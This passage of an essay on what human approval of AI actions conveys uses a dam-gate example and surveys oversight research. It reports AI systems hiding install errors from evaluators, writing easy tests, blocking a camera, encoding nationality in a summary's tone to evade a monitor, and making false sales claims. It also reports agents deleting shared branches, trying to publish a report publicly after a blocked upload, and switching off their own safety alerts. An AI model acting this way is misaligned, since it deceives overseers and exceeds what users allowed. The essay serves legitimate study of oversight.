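They could avoid this problem by defining the event through its results, as Karni does. "Opening makes a wetland and shutting makes farmland" doesn't mention a spring, and Ana can give it a probability of 0.8 while Ben gives it 0.2. The tests then work as they did for clay, and the agreement fails the tests. But this requires Ana and Ben to describe the results in the same terms. If Ana wants a charged spring for its own sake and Ben wants healthy soil, they have no common list of results for defining the event.

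A third person could write a list of states that included both the spring and the soil, but that person's choices would then affect the verdict. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a state can change the result of their test. For example, the new state might be one in which opening the gate makes half the meadow a perfect wetland and the other half perfect farmland. Ana and Ben would both want the gate open if they shared a belief that this state was certain, so their agreement would now pass the test. Qu's version would block this if both gave the new state a probability of zero, but not if neither had thought of it and so had no probability for it.

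Without common events, it may even be impossible to tell whether an agreement is spurious. Ana might vote to open the gate because she expects the spring to recharge, and Ben because he expects the soil to clear. Their reasons differ, but they contradict each other only if the two outcomes can't both happen. Neither model settles whether they can, because neither includes the other person's hidden variable.

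Critch's method handles this better because the weights depend only on what each model predicts about shared observations. Ana and Ben need to agree on what the gauge read and what each of them had predicted, but not on what caused the reading. But if their models predict every reading equally well, the weights will not change, however wrong one of them is about the spring. Very different models of a river sometimes come close to this.

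## When a person approves an AI system's action, what have they approved?

So far the program at the dam has only carried out what Ana and Ben chose, so the conflicting models have both belonged to people. Suppose they replace the program with an AI system that has learned its own model of the valley from years of gauge readings. Each hour the system proposes a gate setting, and Ana approves or rejects it. The system's model may contain hidden variables that resemble neither her spring nor Ben's soil. But Ana is judging only the gate setting, so perhaps she doesn't need to know anything about those variables.

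### Rating actions instead of setting goals

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer, after thinking at length, would rate each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead looks for the action that best achieves some goal.

Christiano thought approval would be easier to get right than goals. An overseer who judges outcomes may have to evaluate the whole future, whereas one who approves actions only has to judge the next action. The overseer doesn't have to decide in advance how the agent should respond if, say, a dam cracks, and can judge the response when it happens. An overseer who rates actions carelessly will get a careless agent, which is less dangerous than an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. The disadvantage is that the agent will take a brilliant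 action only if the overseer can tell it is good. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, traces much of Christiano's work to the intuition that such agents wouldn't lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors wouldn't want them to. It adds that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

An overseer who rates actions still has to think about outcomes. Christiano advised rating one action above another if it seems likely to have better consequences. The size of the gap between ratings also matters. In one of his examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, the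 agent takes the detour, but only because the ratings now include a judgement of how bad a collapse would be.

The agent and the overseer also need to share some concepts. In the easiest case Christiano considered, the agent can answer questions in ordinary language, such as how highly the overseer would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1. In a harder case, they share only mathematics, and someone has to define the overseer's approval as the output of a precise calculation. In an even harder case, the agent has to learn what approval is from labelled examples. Christiano expected real systems to share some of our concepts but not all of them.

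Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. A computer can't check whether its overseer would approve of each movement of a number in memory, because checking would require moving more numbers. As with motor commands, actions described at a low enough level to be unambiguous may be too low-level for anyone to judge.

### The result the overseer imagines

Suppose the system proposes 3, and Ana's screen shows "Set the gate to 3". Using her own model, Ana predicts that the spring will recharge and the meadow will stay dry, so she approves. The system proposed 3 because of some internal variable that nobody has named, and may predict neither result. Ana has approved both the digit and the result she expects, but the system receives only her approval of the digit. She and the system could agree on 3 for contradictory reasons.

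Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how an overseer could find out what an AI system has learned. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. People approve plans whose predicted pictures look good, but a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's model may represent the theft even though the pictures don't show it.

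People could train a second program, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they knew the answer. A reporter that translated the model's knowledge would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicted what a person would conclude from the pictures. The two would give different answers only when the pictures misled people, and in those cases people couldn't supply the right answers for training.

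A good translation would help Ana with some questions more than others. "Will the river be less than three metres deep?" probably corresponds to something in any model that predicts the gauge readings well, but "Is the spring charged?" may not correspond to anything in the system's model, either because the system represents the water differently or because there is no spring.

Ana could reply that she doesn't have to imagine the right result as long as she gives the right verdict. Clara, the dam keeper, might do this with floods. If Ana had approved 500 settings and the meadow had stayed dry after 495 of them, she would have good evidence that her approvals were reliable, whatever she thought about the spring.

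That record is less reassuring if the system searches for proposals she will like. Suppose the system can choose among 1,000 schedules for the gate, 900 of which would harm the meadow. Ana recognises all the good ones but mistakes 1% of the harmful ones for good, so she would judge 991 of the 1,000 correctly, approving 100 good schedules and 9 harmful ones. If the system picked an approved schedule at random, it would pick a harmful one about 8% of the time. But if those 9 look best to her because she can't see the harm they would do, a system that picks the schedule she rates highest will pick a harmful one every time.

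Overseers could make fewer of these mistakes if they saw more of what happened, learned the results before judging, or had help from explanations and tools. Several studies have examined how much these measures would help.

### When the overseer sees only a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF, which trains an AI on people's comparisons of its behavior, when those people see only part of what happens. In the main example, an agent installs graphics software called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the agent can hide any error messages.

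Suppose the installation works half the time. The user values success at 6, a failure they know about at −2, and a hidden failure at −4. Reporting errors openly is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and hiding them is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If they give probability $p$ to a hidden failure and value not trying at 0, hiding errors seems to be worth

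$$0.5\times6+0.5\times(-4p)=3-2p.$$

This is more than 2 whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so an agent trained on a trusting user's ratings will learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated agent with their own numbers, and it switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so a suspicious evaluator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then compared with the best policy,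 the one that looks best makes people overestimate it more, sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, or does both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

If the learning algorithm is given what evaluators believe when they see each log, it can partly correct for this. In four test settings, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a method that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can't learn from any set of ratings how much the evaluator would mind that.

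### Working out what the overseer believed

People rarely have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe an evaluator by a list of features they care about. They use "ontology" for a function that gives the true strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ of each feature $\omega$ in each course of events $\xi$. A second function gives the strength $\epsilon_\omega(\xi)$ that the evaluator believes it has. If $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes the feature, then

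$$\text{value}(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega,\qquad \text{rating}(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega.$$

In one example, a person rates pieces of computer code and cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but contains a security hole that the person doesn't notice. Suppose they rate it 4, for its validity. If a security hole is worth −10 to them, the code's real value to them is −6. As long as they never notice a security hole in any of the code they rate, their ratings would be the same even if they liked security holes. A system trained on the ratings could therefore end up adding holes on purpose.

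A system can correct for this mistake if the person also rates a valid piece of code with a hole they do notice. If they give it −6, subtracting the 4 for validity shows that they value a hole at −10. A system with records of which pieces have holes, and which holes the person noticed, can then calculate that the first piece is also worth −6 to them, even though they still believe they approved safe code. An approval is therefore much better evidence of what someone values when it is combined with information about what they thought they were approving.

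This requires knowing a lot about the evaluator. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses. They prove that a different set of features also works if a linear formula translates it into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. They suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, but their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that anyone could find one.

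The framework also assumes that each feature has a true strength in every course of events. This is reasonable for security holes, which exist in code whether or not anyone notices them. But if the valley has no spring, "the spring is charged" has no true strength for a translation to recover. A system might learn to predict when Ana will believe that the spring is charged, but she wants more than that belief.

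### Waiting to see the result

If overseers make mistakes because they predict badly, they could wait and judge the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that help people shop. In ordinary RLHF, people rate the advice when the conversation ends, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In one example, a customer wants an 8K television, and a chatbot trained this way claims that two of the three on sale have 8K resolution, when none does.

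Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on ratings given after a simulated result. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and then rated the chatbot's advice. The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

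They then recruited 200 people to use one chatbot or the other in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and participants rated the advice again. The researchers also gave each decision a score of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price.

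| Ratings used in training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | Decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before people learned the results, they liked the two chatbots about equally, so their approval gave almost no indication of which one was serving them better. This is good evidence for judging by results when people can recognise a good result.

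The shoppers could do this because the result came in their own terms: someone who needs an 8K television can understand "this one isn't 8K". The theory also assumes that the human and the AI system share one world model, although they may have different beliefs about the current state. Ana and the system at the dam don't share a world model. If the system simulated the next day for her, it could show her the gauge readings and a picture of the meadow, but it could report on the spring only if someone had already solved the translation problem.

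### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that overseers of very capable systems should avoid judging by results. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. A system that earns points for good results may find a plan whose first step corrupts the measurement of a later one. In their method, the system learns only from a score for its next step. That score has two parts, an immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. In state $s$, the system learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

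$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

Suppose setting the gate to 4 scores 3 points this hour and 3 the next, while setting it to 2 scores 1 point this hour and 9 the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the points and favours 2, by 10 to 6. With the new method, Ana supplies the estimate for the second hour. She sees no reason to expect a higher score after 2, so she predicts 3 points after either setting. The system then favours 4, by 6 to 4.

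If the 9 points were real and came from a hidden variable that Ana's model lacks, she lost 4 points through her approval. But if they came from silt that buried the gauge and made the river look calm, her approval protected her without her having to know about the silt. So the method deliberately keeps the system to plans that make sense within Ana's ontology, rather than freeing her from it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and received a score based on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its scores were high but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The model trained one step at a time had lower scores but wrote better code. In another setting, a simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole in view of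 a camera. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box, while those that planned one step ahead did not. Even when the researchers added a lot of random error to the overseer's estimates, the agent could perform well without cheating if it planned a suitable number of steps ahead.

The third setting shows most clearly how an overseer can approve something without knowing what it contains. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing an English applicant's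 finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers switched the nationalities on the applications, the model's decisions became much less accurate, so it must have been using them. The model trained one step at a time was unaffected by the switch and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

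The monitor and the model had the same text, but the monitor treated its tone as irrelevant, while the model's second step used the tone as a code. This is the same problem as Ana and the system taking the digit 3 to mean different results, except that here training had produced an interpretation that defeated the purpose of the approval.

The cheating returned when approval depended on results. In one version, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a weakness of methods like Liang and colleagues', but they accept that their own method can't stop cheating within a single step, such as telling customers what they want to hear, as happened in the shopping experiment. Overseers who judge in advance are easier to flatter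 than those who wait for the result, though waiting means they have to worry about what the system did to produce it.

Better tools don't remove this difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will work. The traders might notice the hidden code and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the model was cheating. The overseer, who had asked only how well the summary would work, would then approve it. Explanations have a similar problem, since a system that explains its actions before approval has another way to persuade the overseer.

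The method's main drawback is weaker performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with their method would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because no human would have approved it. They presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025. They also advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which depends on the overseer's model of the situation. For Ana, a step may be an hour of gate settings, or a whole night if she thinks the spring changes slowly.

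### What people click on

Many people now approve AI actions every day. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode they ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful person would also approve most of them.

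To find out how carefully people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran this study to support its decision to make the automated check the default, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. Still, the decline suggests that people paid less attention to the requests as the session went on.

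We can't tell from a refusal rate what the testers who approved the command thought they were approving. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it and misunderstood it. Those who didn't read it need fewer interruptions, and those who misunderstood it need a better description.

| What the person approves | What it makes definite | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A command, such as `git reset --hard` | The exact text the computer will run | Which unsaved changes it will destroy |
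| A summary, such as "delete old branches" | The purpose, in familiar words | Which branches are old, and whose copies will go |
| A plan for the whole task | The goal and the order of the steps | The exact commands, and what happens if a step fails |

The text of a command is the closest thing to a shared label, because the person and the computer have exactly the same characters. But the command's effect depends on the rest of the machine. The command in the table could destroy a week's work if there are unsaved changes, and is harmless otherwise. A command can also run a file that the agent wrote earlier, in which case the approval request doesn't show what the command will do. Some users approve whole classes of command in advance, such as any that begins with "python". That permission is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can, so Anthropic's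 automatic mode ignores such rules.

A summary is easier to read because it uses the person's own categories, but the agent decides what belongs in them. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent chose branches by name and tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Both requests were clear enough to the people who wrote them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes a related case, in which an agent under routine instructions not to send chat messages switched off safety alerts, for reasons OpenAI could not fully explain.

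Even when the check is automated, it still has to determine what the user approved. Before releasing its automatic mode, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

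People seem to examine plans more closely than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single requests. This doesn't prove that they understand plans better, since a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. But users can compare a plan with what they want. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which matters when no single step looks harmful, as when an agent writes a dangerous file and later runs it.

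A plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. If someone had approved "share the report", that wording would have covered both the upload and the publication.

A request could combine these levels by showing the command, its purpose and the effects the computer can check in advance. "This will discard changes to 14 files" is more useful than `git reset --hard` if the user thinks of their work as files. At the dam, the system could show Ana the setting and the gauge readings it predicts for the next day. She would be approving a digit and a forecast she could check, and she could stop trusting the system if its forecasts kept failing. She would still have to decide for herself what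 those readings meant for the spring.
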